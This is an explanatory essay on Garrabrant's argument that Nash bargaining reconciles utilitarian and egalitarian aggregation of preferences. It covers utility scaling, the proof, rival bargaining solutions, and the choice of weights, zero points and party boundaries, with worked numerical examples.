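# Garrabrant's "Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism": Nash bargaining as a way to combine the preferences of people or subagents

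## What has to be known before several people's preferences can be combined

Preference aggregation is the problem of making one choice for several parties who want different things. The parties may be the citizens of a country, two spouses deciding where to live, or the competing motives of a single person. Utilitarians add up how well everyone does and choose the option with the largest total. Egalitarians, in one common version, choose the option under which the worst-off party does best. The two often disagree. In *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 21 November 2022, the mathematician Scott Garrabrant argued that they agree if how well each party does is measured in the right units. They then both choose the option that game theorists call the Nash bargaining solution.

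Garrabrant describes the post as "mostly propaganda for the Nash Bargaining solution". It is the first of eight posts in Garrabrant's sequence *Geometric Rationality* (2022), which is about techniques that tend to maximize a geometric expectation. An ordinary expectation multiplies each value by its probability and adds the results, while a geometric expectation raises each value to the power of its probability and multiplies the results. These techniques include Nash bargaining and Kelly betting, a rule for deciding what share of one's money to bet.

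The argument starts from a shortage. Both the utilitarian and the egalitarian need numbers that people's preferences do not supply.

### Where utility numbers come from

A ranking shows which option a person likes better, but not by how much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* illustrates the usual way to measure this. In its example, someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. They are offered a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and the odds are adjusted until they like the lottery exactly as much as a guaranteed trip to Bangkok. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, then Bangkok is at 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1.

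In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out when this procedure gives consistent answers. The person must be able to compare any two options, and the comparisons must not run in circles. If an option ranks between two others, the person must find some lottery over those two equally good. Mixing the same third lottery into two options must never change which of them the person prefers, a condition called the independence axiom. Anyone who meets these conditions has a utility function, an assignment of numbers to outcomes such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

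Real people's preferences do not always satisfy the independence axiom. Many people would take a sure $2,400 over a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet many of the same people prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. The second pair of options is the first with a 66% chance of $2,400 removed from each, so these preferences together violate the axiom. This is the Allais paradox, and decision theorists still disagree about whether to fault the preferences or the axiom.

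Charlie Steiner, commenting on Garrabrant's post, raised a more basic objection. Humans are physical systems, and assigning them utility functions is a way of modeling them. Different modelers can reach an impasse over what somebody "really wants". Garrabrant had already conceded part of this, writing that utility functions "are not a real thing" and that the preference ordering is closer to one. But the argument still requires the ordering to be a fact about the person, which Garrabrant assumes without defending and Steiner doubts.

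Even if we accept the ordering, setting Amsterdam to 0 and Cardiff to 1 was a free choice. If Amsterdam were 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok would be 4, still three quarters of the way up. In general, if U is a utility function for some person, so is aU + b, for any positive number a and any number b. Changing b moves the zero point, and the scaling factor a sets the size of one unit. Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in the same two ways, but they both measure temperature, while the utilities of two different people don't measure any common quantity.

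None of this matters for one person deciding alone, but it starts to matter with two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that two travelers could share the whole ranking, and the 3/4 as well, even though one would be thrilled to go to Cardiff and the other considers it the best of several bad options. So "Ann gains more than Ben loses" has no meaning yet. Multiplying Ben's numbers by ten changes nothing about what Ben wants, but it may turn that sentence from true to false.

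*Unpacking Geometric Rationality*, a later post by a reader working through the sequence, assumes that a conversion rate between two people's utilities exists but that nobody can infer it from their preferences. For example, learning that you love pizza and I love sushi does not reveal the rate. Garrabrant goes further and says that such comparisons "don't make sense". The difference matters little to someone who has to choose today, because they don't have a rate to use in either case.

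One might reply that happiness is what counts, and that we compare people's happiness all the time, but Garrabrant's post is about preference utilitarianism. Anthony DiGiovanni objected that utilitarians usually want to maximize welfare, which is different from satisfying goals. If someone kicks a puppy and I never hear of it, this goes against my goals but arguably doesn't reduce my welfare. DiGiovanni also doubted that most utilitarians would feel bound to make paperclips if 99.99% of all agents wanted nothing but paperclips. Caspar Oesterheld answered that "utilitarianism" in social choice theory nearly always refers to preferences, because utility functions have a firm foundation there and numerical happiness has none. Garrabrant agreed that the post should have carried a disclaimer. Someone who cares only about welfare can accept all the mathematics and still deny that it bears on ethics.

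### Two rules from behind the veil of ignorance

Garrabrant defines both rules with the veil of ignorance, the thought experiment of choosing for a group without knowing which member you are. The chooser faces two layers of uncertainty. The inner layer is about what will follow from the choice, including the outcome of any lottery the chooser picks. Averaging over it gives each party an expected utility. The outer layer is about which member the chooser is, and the two rules differ only in how they treat it.

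The utilitarian rule averages again. It maximizes what Garrabrant calls "expected expected utility", which for two parties is

p₁ × (expected utility of party 1) + p₂ × (expected utility of party 2),

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of turning out to be each of them. These probabilities are the parties' weights. The economist John Harsanyi used the same construction in the 1950s. Grant, Kajii and colleagues (2009), in *Generalized Utilitarianism and Harsanyi's Impartial Observer Theorem*, call the outer layer an identity lottery, or "accidents of birth", and the inner one an outcome lottery, or "life chances". Harsanyi wanted the weights to be equal. Garrabrant does not, on the ground that people "exist to different extents", above all future people who may never be born.

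The egalitarian rule maximizes the expected utility of the worst-off party instead of the average across parties. If one party can gain no more but others can, Garrabrant repeats the procedure for those others, on condition that nobody drops below the minimum already secured. When lotteries are available, the rule tends to give everyone the same expected utility, because any surplus one party has can usually be used to raise the worst-off party.

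The worst-off rule is familiar from John Rawls, but his veil of ignorance hides much more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, Rawls's parties do not know their own values, or even particular facts about their society, so they bargain over goods that anyone would want, such as liberties, opportunities and income. Garrabrant's chooser, like Harsanyi's, knows everybody's preferences in full and doesn't know only which person they are. Rawls hid more because a chooser who takes existing desires as given must also serve the racial prejudices that an unjust society has bred. Garrabrant's procedure does not filter out those prejudices.

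The label "egalitarian" also drew an objection from the commenter SMK, who called Garrabrant's definition controversial and nonstandard. The definition is the decision rule underlying Rawls's theory, SMK argued, and other philosophers have challenged Rawls's claim that the theory is egalitarian. The usage is still common, and the philosopher Jacob Barrett notes that people often interpret the principle as highly egalitarian. But the rule depends only on how well off the worst-off person is, not on the gaps between people, so a change that brings the poorest person a penny and the richest a fortune counts as an improvement under it. SMK also cited Roemer's *Egalitarianism against the Veil of Ignorance* (2001), which extends Harsanyi's argument and derives a rule that moves resources from disabled people to able ones. That result is a reason to doubt that a veil of ignorance produces equality,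 but not an objection to the worst-off rule, which Garrabrant stipulates rather than derives.

### Ann and Ben

A small example shows what the two rules do. Ann and Ben must settle on one of three options, X, Y or C, or on a lottery over them. Ann likes X best, Ben likes Y best, and C is a compromise. Ann finds C exactly as good as a 75% chance of X and a 25% chance of Y, while Ben finds it exactly as good as a 40% chance of X and a 60% chance of Y. These rankings and indifferences are the only facts about their preferences in the example. The table turns them into utilities by setting each person's least preferred option at 0 and, arbitrarily, Ann's favorite at 4 and Ben's at 1.

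| Option | Ann | Ben | Average | Ben × 10 | Average with Ben × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Y | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 10 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 6 | 4.5 |

With equal weights, the utilitarian rule picks X, and Ben gets nothing. No lottery has a higher average utility than X, because a lottery's average lies between the averages of the options it mixes.

The egalitarian rule does select a lottery. If C is chosen with probability p and Y otherwise, Ann's expected utility is 3p and Ben's is 1 − 0.4p. These are equal when p is 1/3.4, or about 29%, which gives each of them 0.88. Any other p would leave one of them with less. Mixing X with Y instead would give each of them only 0.8.

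Multiplying Ben's numbers by ten doesn't change what he wants, but it moves the utilitarian choice from X to Y, which he prefers. (A factor between about 1.7 and 7.5 would make it C.) The egalitarian choice moves in the opposite direction, which leaves Ben worse off. It becomes a lottery of about 57% C and 43% X, worth 3.43 to each person on the new scale. On Ben's old scale that is 0.34, down from 0.88.

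Garrabrant makes the same point with two utility monsters, Robert Nozick's term for beings so good at turning resources into utility that utilitarians would have to give them everything. Garrabrant's Cookie Monster gets "a bazillion utility" from every cookie, so the utilitarian rule devotes almost everything to cookies. Oscar the Grouch hates everything, and his utility runs from zero to one bazillionth. He is therefore nearly always the worst-off party, and the egalitarian rule spends almost everything on raising his utility by a tiny amount. Rescaling can turn anyone into a monster, even someone with ordinary preferences. If Ben's original numbers are divided by a hundred, he becomes an Oscar, and the egalitarian rule gives Y, his favorite, a probability of about 99.7%. The results of either rule are therefore only as justified as the scaling used.

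### Which of the missing numbers can be found

Only the egalitarian rule depends on the zero point. Adding 1 to each of Ben's original utilities raises every average by half a point, so the utilitarian rule still picks X. Under the egalitarian rule, Ben now counts as better off, so the choice shifts toward Ann and the probability of C rises from 29% to 59%.

The utilitarian rule needs a weight for each party. Giving Ben ten times Ann's weight has the same effect as multiplying his utilities by ten, because the rule uses only the product of weight and scaling factor. Garrabrant warns that this makes it easy to confuse how much Ben counts with how large a unit of his utility is. The egalitarian rule ignores weights, so a party the chooser has a 1% chance of being matters as much as one with a 50% chance. But it does need a list of who counts, as the commenter jsd observed, in order to find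 the worst-off party.

So the utilitarian rule needs weights and scaling factors, while the egalitarian rule needs zero points and scaling factors, plus the list. This fits the classification in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, where utilitarianism becomes possible when gains and losses can be compared between people, and the worst-off rule becomes possible when levels of utility can be. Switching to a third rule does not easily avoid the problem. Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem still holds when each person has a full utility function, as long as nothing connects one person's scale to another's. With three or more options, no method of ranking them for the group then meets all of Arrow's conditions, which include that no one person dictates the result.

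Garrabrant thinks two of the three unknowns can be worked out. The weights feel to him "more like an empirical question", similar to asking how likely one was, in advance, to be each person. The zero points should describe a default world that is achievable, so that everyone can do at least that well. Both suggestions are sketches and leave plenty to argue about. He has no suggestion for the scaling factors ("I got nothing"), which is a problem because they are the only input that both rules require.

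One obvious approach is to give everybody the same range, from 0 for their least preferred option to 1 for their most preferred. For Ann and Ben this means dividing Ann's numbers by four, and the utilitarian rule then picks C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the standard objection about expensive tastes. Equal ranges treat a modest person content with cheap food as no better off than someone satisfied only by caviar, and it is far from clear that this is fair. Another commenter, tailcalled, suggested that if acting costs people something, the cost might serve as a common unit, but was not sure this was a good solution. Abram Demski took "I got nothing" to be rhetorical, because a few paragraphs later Garrabrant proposes his own scaling, which uses only the weights, the zero points and the available options.

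## Finding the choice on which utilitarian and egalitarian rules agree

Garrabrant finds the missing scaling factors by starting with a rule whose result does not depend on them. He then picks the units in which that result leaves everyone equally well off. In those units, the utilitarian and egalitarian rules also give that result.

### Multiplying instead of adding

The rule replaces the average with a geometric expectation. Suppose the parties have weights w₁, …, wₙ that add up to 1, and some option gives them expected utilities u₁, …, uₙ above their zero points. The option's geometric expectation is

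G = u₁^w₁ × u₂^w₂ × … × uₙ^wₙ.

The Nash bargaining solution is the option or lottery with the largest G. For two parties with equal weights, G is the square root of u₁ × u₂. X and Y score zero because each leaves Ann or Ben with nothing. C scores √(3 × 0.6), or about 1.34, and no lottery beats it. For example, moving a tenth of the probability from C to Y lowers the product from 1.8 to about 1.73.

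Textbooks usually describe Nash bargaining as maximizing the product of the utilities, while Garrabrant's proof maximizes the expected logarithm, w₁ ln u₁ + … + wₙ ln uₙ. With equal weights, both give the same choice, because the expected logarithm is ln G, G is the nth root of the product, and a larger number always has a larger root and a larger logarithm. With unequal weights, each utility in the product needs its weight as an exponent.

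Multiplying Ben's utilities by ten multiplies every option's G by √10, so C still has the highest G, although the same change moved the utilitarian choice from X to Y. We can therefore choose the units after finding the Nash solution, and Garrabrant chooses them so that everyone's utility there is 1. Here that means dividing Ann's utilities by 3 and Ben's by 0.6.

| Option | Ann ÷ 3 | Ben ÷ 0.6 | Average |
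|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1.33 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Y | 0 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The utilitarian rule now picks C. The egalitarian rule also picks C, because a lottery that gave both people more than 1 would have an average above 1, and no lottery has an average that high.

This requires that lotteries be available and that some option or lottery give everyone positive utility, since otherwise G is the same for every option. Suppose Ann and Ben could only choose between an option that gives her a utility of 3 and him 1, and one that gives her 1 and him 2.9. The first has a slightly higher product. But if their utilities are rescaled so that the first gives each of them 1, the second has an average of about 1.6, so the utilitarian rule selects the second. If they may toss a coin between the two, the coin toss has a higher product than either option, and the conflict disappears.

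### Why the two rules agree

The proof in Garrabrant's post covers any number of parties with any positive weights. It starts with arbitrary units of utility and takes the option or lottery, N, that maximizes the weighted average of the logarithms of the parties' utilities. Everyone gets positive utility under N, because the logarithm falls without limit as utility approaches zero. No choice with different utilities can tie with N, because the logarithm curves downward, so a coin toss between the two would beat both.

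The next step is to divide each party's utilities by what that party gets under N, so that everyone gets 1 under N. This only subtracts a constant from each logarithm, so N still maximizes the expected logarithm.

The proof must still show that N also maximizes the weighted average, which is now 1 under N. Suppose some choice B had an average of 1 + ε, with ε positive. Consider the lottery that yields B with probability p and N otherwise. Its average is 1 + pε, which rises at rate ε as p grows from zero. Garrabrant then states that the expected logarithm has the same derivative. The commenter martinkunev asked which functions Garrabrant was differentiating.

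Both are functions of p. If a party's utility u changes at the rate u′ as p grows, the weighted average changes at the rate

w₁u₁′ + … + wₙuₙ′.

The derivative of ln u is u′/u, so the expected logarithm changes at the rate

w₁u₁′/u₁ + … + wₙuₙ′/uₙ.

At p = 0 every u is 1, so the two rates are equal. A small chance of B would therefore raise the expected logarithm above its value at N. But N already maximizes the expected logarithm, so B cannot exist.

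The step works only in the rescaled units. In Ann and Ben's original units, a shift from C toward X raises the average at a rate of 0.2 but lowers the expected logarithm at a rate of 1/3. In the rescaled units, the shift lowers both at a rate of 1/3.

The egalitarian half of the proof relies on the fact that the weighted average cannot exceed 1. If anyone got more than 1 while nobody got less than 1, the average would exceed 1. So the worst-off party can get at most 1, and gets 1 only when everyone does.

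### Whether any other choice would do

Caspar Oesterheld noticed that this argument shows that Nash's choice has the property, but not that it is the only choice that does. Garrabrant proved this in a comment. Suppose that in some units a choice is utilitarian and gives everyone the same utility. Multiplying all utilities by the same number affects neither rule, so we can let that utility be 1. Since the choice is utilitarian, every option has a weighted average utility of at most 1. An average of logarithms never exceeds the logarithm of the average, so every option has an expected logarithm of at most ln 1, which is 0. The original choice reaches 0, so it maximizes the expected logarithm and must be Nash's. Several lotteries may produce the same utilities, but the utilities are unique, and so are the ratios between the scaling factors.

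The proof requires everyone to end up with equal utility. With three or more parties, maximizing the utility of the worst-off one isn't enough. In Garrabrant's counterexample, three equally weighted people have utilities a, b and c, where a can be at most 1 and b² + c² can be at most 1. The Nash bargaining solution is a = 1, with b and c both about 0.71.

If we now multiply the first person's utilities by 0.1, the second's by 0.8 and the third's by 0.6, the utilitarian rule chooses a = 1, b = 0.8 and c = 0.6. In the new units, the three people get 0.1, 0.64 and 0.36. The first person is the worst off and can't gain any more, so this choice also maximizes the minimum utility. With different scaling factors, any other point on the arc where b and c are both positive would satisfy both rules in the same way.

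Garrabrant's full egalitarian rule would next apply to the other two people. It excludes this choice because the third person could gain at the second's expense without anyone falling below the minimum. Garrabrant was unsure whether that version guarantees uniqueness in general.

### Nash, Shapley and Yaari

Garrabrant presents the argument as a less standard route to a known solution, and most of it is old. In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), Nash considered two people who can gain by cooperating and get zero utility if they don't. He required that no available alternative be better for both, that two people in symmetrical positions get the same utility, and that the units of utility not affect the choice. He also required that if the two would agree on some bargain, they still agree on it after other bargains become unavailable, a condition now known as independence of irrelevant alternatives.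 Nash proved that only maximizing the product of their utilities meets all these conditions.

Nash's proof contains the utilitarian half of Garrabrant's. Nash rescales the utilities so that the bargain with the largest product of utilities gives each person 1. He then shows that no available bargain has utilities summing to more than 2, because a lottery between such a bargain and the first one would have a product above 1. Nash uses this as a step toward another result and draws no conclusion about utilitarianism.

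The idea came from Lloyd Shapley, whose *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games* (1967, published 1969) counted an outcome as acceptable only if some scaling factors make it both efficient (it maximizes the total) and equitable (it shares the gains fairly). According to Matveenko's *Bargaining powers, a surface of weights, and implementation of the Nash bargaining*, Menahem Yaari interpreted these two criteria as utilitarian and egalitarian in 1981.

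Matveenko also proves the theorem for parties with unequal bargaining power. The utilitarian rule must then multiply each party's utility by both its scaling factor and its bargaining power, while the egalitarian rule uses only the scaling factor. Like Garrabrant, Matveenko therefore keeps the bargaining weights separate from the scaling factors. Garrabrant's version is still distinctive in interpreting the weights as probabilities behind the veil of ignorance.

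### How equal is "equally well off"?

Ann and Ben are equal at C only because we divided each person's utility by what C gives them. We could make them equal at any other choice that gives both of them something in the same way. A coin toss between X and Y is worth 2 to Ann and 0.5 to Ben, so dividing by those numbers gives each of them 1. But in those units C has an average of 1.35, which is higher than the coin toss's 1, so the utilitarian rule rejects the coin toss. According to the theorem, only Nash's choice can satisfy both rules in the same set of units.

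The units still depend on the available options, not only on Ann and Ben. At C, one unit of Ben's original utility counts as much as five of Ann's. If C were no longer available, Nash's choice would be the coin toss, and one of Ben's units would count as much as four of Ann's, even though their preferences between X and Y would be unchanged. Shapley's *Utility comparison and the theory of games* (1988 reprint) treats comparing utilities between people as a "nonbasic, derivative concept", implicit in the solution of a bargaining problem. On that view, the changing rate is not a problem, because it works like a price. But the rate does not show an egalitarian whether Ann's life is going better than Ben's.

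Sometimes a common unit is available from the start. Nash considered bargainers who can pay each other and whose utility is roughly proportional to money. They maximize their joint profit and split it equally, so their gains are equal in dollars. The Nash solution also has a guarantee that holds in any units. Rachmilevitch (2014) notes in *The Nash solution is more utilitarian than egalitarian* that, with two parties, each gets at least half of the most they could get. At C, Ann gets 75% of her maximum and Ben gets 60% of his.

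Rachmilevitch's own question was whether the compromise favors the utilitarian or the egalitarian choice when the original utilities are comparable. With two parties, Nash's choice always lies between those two choices on the Pareto frontier. For Ann and Ben, C lies between the utilitarian and egalitarian choices in the original units. It still does when Ben's numbers are multiplied by ten, but the other two choices swap sides.

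Rachmilevitch proved that whenever Nash's choice is egalitarian in the given units, it is also utilitarian, but a utilitarian Nash choice need not be egalitarian. In Ann and Ben's case, C is the utilitarian choice when Ben's numbers are multiplied by any factor from about 1.7 to 7.5, but the egalitarian choice only when the factor is exactly 5. This happens because C is a corner of the set of available utilities. If the edge of that set is a smooth curve, Nash's choice is egalitarian whenever it is utilitarian.

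The solution leans utilitarian in a second sense. If each person's utility runs from 0 to 1, Nash's choice lies between the utilitarian choice and the one that maximizes the average of the utilitarian objective (the sum of utilities) and the egalitarian objective (the minimum utility).

In a 2023 paper, Rachmilevitch qualified the verdict. Two people divide a pie, and each gains less utility from an additional slice the more they already have. At the Nash division, the ratio of marginal utility to utility is the same for both. If this ratio is below 1, the division is closer to the utilitarian one, and if it is above 1, closer to the egalitarian one. The comparison uses a midpoint that gives utility and marginal utility equal importance. However, marginal utility depends on the unit used to measure the pie. Measuring in eighths instead of whole pies divides the ratio by eight, which can change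 the result from closer to egalitarian to closer to utilitarian even though the division is the same. I put more trust in the earlier result about when the choices coincide, because it doesn't depend on this unit.

For larger groups, the Nash solution does not always lie between the utilitarian and egalitarian solutions. Rachmilevitch gives a three-person example, which we illustrate with our own numbers. Suppose a whole pie is worth 10 to the first person, 6 to the second and 1 to the third, and the value of a share is proportional to its size. The utilitarian rule gives the whole pie to the first person, and the egalitarian rule gives each person a value of about 0.8. The Nash solution gives each person a third of the pie, so the second person gets a value of 2, more than under either of the other rules. Garrabrant's theorem still holds here, but it does not imply that the Nash solution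 is an average of the other two solutions when the units of utility are fixed beforehand.

### Other rules that ignore the units

Other solutions besides Nash's are unaffected by rescaling. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, showed that a different set of four axioms leads to another unique solution for two people. Their solution sets each person's zero point at 0 and best available result at 1, then applies the egalitarian rule. Relative utilitarianism, the equal-range approach that already picked C for Ann and Ben, maximizes the sum in the same units. Both methods recompute the units for every problem, so the starting units make no difference.

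| Rule | Choice in the original units | Choice with Ben × 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | X | Y |
| Egalitarian | 29% C, 71% Y | 57% C, 43% X |
| Nash | C | C |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 87% C, 13% Y | 87% C, 13% Y |
| Relative utilitarian | C | C |

The Kalai-Smorodinsky lottery gives Ann and Ben each about 65% of their maximum, which someone might reasonably find more equal than Nash's 75% and 60%. Its advocates reject independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose every result that gives Ben more than 0.6 is removed, while X, C and both zero points stay the same. Nash's solution is still C, although C is now Ben's best possible result. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution shifts against him, to a lottery of 80% C and 20% X. The two solutions differ mainly on whether Ben's claim should weaken when he loses options he wasn't going to get. Garrabrant's theorem assumes that equality and the largest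 total must be measured in the same units, but it doesn't assume independence of irrelevant alternatives. In 0-to-1 units, the utilitarian and egalitarian rules can disagree, as they do here.

Steinerberger (2026), in *A Metric on Solutions of the Bargaining Problem*, measured how far apart such solutions can get when each person's utility runs from 0 to 1. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions are never more than about 0.37 apart, but relative utilitarianism can be about 0.71 away from either. The gap approaches 0.71 when C is unavailable and X gives Ben a utility of, say, 0.01. The other two solutions then choose a nearly even lottery between X and Y, while relative utilitarianism chooses X outright because its utilities sum to 1.01 and Y's sum to 1, so rescaling everyone's utilities to the same range does not entirely eliminate utility monsters.

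Still, relative utilitarianism also follows from a set of axioms, given in *Rational Bargaining* (Peitler 2024). One of them requires that a choice that is best when lotteries are unavailable remain among the best when they become available. The Nash solution violates this axiom because, when two people want one indivisible object, it ranks a coin toss above giving the object to either of them. An expected-utility maximizer would never rank a lottery above all of its possible outcomes. People who see the coin toss as the fair answer will count this against the axiom, but Peitler replies that much of the coin toss's appeal comes from uses such as breaking ties or restraining a biased arbitrator.

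Without the requirement of symmetry, the axioms behind Nash's solution lead to a weighted Nash solution but do not determine the weights, as Nakada and Nakamura (2025) note in *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions*. They also criticize a version of independence of irrelevant alternatives used for rules that may select several options. It implies that if two options are both acceptable, a new option cannot displace one and leave the other. But suppose one option is fair, the other has a high total utility, and nobody can say which is better. A new option that improves on the fair one for everybody should surely replace it without displacing the other. Nakada and Nakamura weaken the condition to allow this and obtain rules that can select several options. The selection always includes the choice of some weighted Nash solution, but in the most permissive case it also includes every option that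 no alternative improves on for everyone.

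## Setting the weights, the zero points and the boundaries between parties

Nash bargaining needs no scaling factors, but someone still has to decide who the parties are and give each one a weight and a zero point. A somewhat wrong weight often doesn't change the outcome. With equal weights, the choice for Ann and Ben was the compromise C, and it stays C as long as Ann's weight is between 0.4 and 0.75, with Ben getting the rest. If Ann's weight is 0.9, the choice becomes a lottery with a 60% chance of X, Ann's favorite, and a 40% chance of C. In the original units, this lottery is worth 3.6 to Ann and 0.24 to Ben.

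If C were unavailable, X would get a probability equal to Ann's weight, and Y a probability equal to Ben's. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, prove this for any two options on which two parties disagree, provided that each party's zero point is the option it likes less. Their parties are moral theories that one person finds plausible, and the weights are that person's confidence in each. Suppose a donor is 70% confident in a theory that favors fighting poverty and 30% confident in one that favors animal welfare. If each theory values every additional dollar to its cause equally, the donor should split the money 70 to 30. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, call proportional splitting intuitively attractive in many cases and note that some philanthropists already do something like it.

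### Where weights come from

People don't have degrees of confidence already assigned to them. The weights that Garrabrant considers nearly empirical are tied to the problem of where priors (the probabilities one assigns before seeing any evidence) come from.

Charlie Steiner thinks that problem has no neutral solution. In one formal theory of induction, a hypothesis gets a higher prior if a shorter computer program can generate it. But the length of a program depends on the programming language (strictly, the universal Turing machine), and different choices give higher priors to different models of what people are and what they want. Steiner concludes that there is no such place as "behind the veil of ignorance". People who imagine being there still use the assumptions that feel natural to them. An agent could even cheat by picking modeling assumptions that only it would endorse, which would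 let it recognize itself behind the veil.

This objection is strongest for future people, whose number and existence are uncertain. It is weaker when the parties already accept a measure of each party's influence. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* gives the example of shareholders, whose weights can be their shares of the votes.

### A bet between possible selves

The least disputable weights in Garrabrant's sequence are ordinary probabilities. Suppose you have $100 and know that a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads. Someone who doesn't know this offers to take either side of a bet at even odds. You maximize your expected wealth by betting everything on heads, which leaves you with $120 on average but nothing if the coin lands tails.

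Garrabrant suggests treating uncertainty about the coin as uncertainty about who you are. You may turn out to be heads-me, with weight 0.6, or tails-me, with weight 0.4. Heads-me controls 60 dollars and bets them on heads, while tails-me bets the other 40 on tails. The two bets mostly cancel, leaving a net bet of 20 dollars on heads, so heads-me ends up with 120 dollars and tails-me with 80.

Nash bargaining gives the same answer if utility is proportional to money and having no money counts as zero. Whatever you bet, the wealth of the two selves adds up to 200 dollars, and the weighted product is largest when heads-me has 60% of that. Kelly's rule recommends the same bet. The usual argument for Kelly betting is about the long run, because someone who stakes everything on heads each time has only a 0.6% chance of having any money left after ten flips. Garrabrant's argument is about fairness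 between the selves, so it applies even to a single bet. But it depends on regarding tails-me as the rightful owner of 40 dollars, which someone who cares only about average wealth has no reason to do.

The selves have more to bargain about when betting costs money. If each winning dollar earns only 95 cents, staking 60 dollars on heads and 40 on tails leaves heads-me with 117 dollars and tails-me with 78. The opposing bets now waste money, and the Nash bargain is a single bet of about 17.89 dollars on heads, which leaves heads-me with the same 117 dollars and tails-me with about 82.

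Betting can also adjust the weights over time. Suppose a second bettor, also with 100 dollars, thinks tails is 90% likely and bets 80 dollars on it at even odds. If the coin lands heads, the first bettor has 120 dollars and the second has 20. The ratio between their fortunes, 6 to 1, is also the ratio between the probabilities they gave to heads (60% and 10%). If we treat wealth as weight, the new weights match those that someone who initially found both bettors equally credible would get from Bayes' rule. This method doesn't determine the initial weights.

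The coin bet also shows how heavily the Nash bargain depends on the zero point. If each self counted having 50 dollars as zero, the bargain would be to bet only 10 dollars.

### Zero points and the need to protect them

So far, Ben's zero point has been X, his least preferred option. Suppose instead that failing to agree with Ann would leave him 2 units below X, which is twice the distance between X and his favorite, Y. Measured from this new zero point, X is worth 2 to him, C 2.6 and Y 3. The choice moves from C to a lottery of two-thirds X and one-third C, and Ben's expected utility on the original scale falls from 0.6 to 0.2.

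A worse fallback hurts Ben because the Nash solution responds to proportional changes in gains. Moving from C to X used to eliminate Ben's entire gain from agreement, but now it removes less than a quarter of it. C remains the solution if his zero point drops by up to 1.2 units, but not if it drops further. If it drops by 2.4 units or more, he gets X for certain.

A bad enough fallback can outweigh a large advantage in weight. Suppose a party with 99% of the weight prefers the first of two options by one unit, and a party with 1% prefers the second by one unit. If disagreement would leave the large party 200 units below its worse option, and the small party no worse off than under its own worse option, the Nash solution is the small party's favorite, with certainty. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe this possibility as a form of fanaticism, in which a theory that someone barely believes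 determines what they do.

So Ann has a reason to make Ben's fallback worse, for instance by threatening him. Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 1*, points out that a fallback can serve as a fixed zero point only if something protects it from what happens during the negotiation. Nash discussed this limitation in 1953. For many people the protection is a home, and the fallback is to "go home and do your own thing". Critch proposes looking first for a physical barrier around each party, such as skin or a fence, and then for a social convention that protects it. If there is neither, one can ask whether the parties would have agreed to respect each other's boundaries behind a veil of ignorance.

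Garrabrant suggests that understanding boundaries might give us the achievable default world from which to measure everyone's gains. The proposal rules out some zero points, such as those created by threats, but it doesn't settle the rest. For example, neighbors may agree on where the fence is but disagree about what each would do on their own side. Critch's veil of ignorance also risks being circular, because Garrabrant's procedure already needs zero points when the chooser steps behind the veil. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on Critch's post, expected conflicts to escalate in steps. If no bargain respected the current boundaries, the parties would retreat to tighter, less comfortable ones and bargain again. Each level of conflict would then provide its own candidate zero point.

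Moral theories and competing motives have no natural fallback if bargaining fails. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call the talk of theories bargaining "only metaphorical" and consider several substitutes. One is the worst result each party could get from any available option, which we first used as the zero point for Ann and Ben. Another is a lottery that picks one party at random, according to the weights, and gives it its favorite option. With equal weights, this zero point would change Ann and Ben's result only slightly, to about 96% C and 4% Y. A third is something outside the set of options, such as doing nothing.

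One of their examples shows an odd side effect of using the worst available option. Abdullah awards grants and is torn between a utilitarianism that counts all sentient animals and one that counts only humans. The table shows how each theory values four applications.

| Application | All sentient animals | Humans only |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers to poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
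| Eradicating a disease locally | 15 | 9 |
| Migraine research that injects rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

Nobody would fund the migraine research, since both theories rank the cash transfers above it. But with equal weights, including it as an option can change who gets the money. Without it, the zero points are 10 and 0, and the Nash solution is to eradicate the disease. Adding it lowers the first theory's zero point to −50, which changes the solution to the cash transfers. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see such effects as a reason to set the zero points using only Pareto optimal options, meaning those where no alternative is better for one party without being worse for another. The migraine research would then no longer affect the zero points.

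Multiplying the parties' utilities can favor a bad option even when the zero points are well chosen. If an option leaves two parties below their zero points, the product of their two negative utilities is positive and may be large. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* therefore discards every option that leaves anyone below zero before it multiplies.

Garrabrant admits at the end of the sequence that it lacks a complete theory, and gives the question "Where do the zero points come from?" as an example of a flaw. The zero points seem to me the least settled of all the inputs and the easiest to abuse.

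### Who counts as one party

Nash bargaining takes an ordinary expectation within each party and a geometric one across parties. Garrabrant calls the line between the two the AM-GM boundary, after the arithmetic and geometric means. Within a party, one part's gain can make up for another's loss, so drawing a boundary around several parts allows them to exploit one another.

Utility monsters return if the boundary of a party is too wide, for example around all of humanity, and nobody maximizes anything if it is too narrow. Suppose a diner thinks restaurant A is 60% likely to be better than restaurant B. If each possibility is a separate party that wants only its own restaurant, the diner goes to A 60% of the time and picks the better restaurant 52% of the time, compared with 60% if they always went to A. Occasionally trying B may be worthwhile for someone who will come back often and learn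 from each meal, but on a single visit it only lowers the chance of picking the better restaurant.

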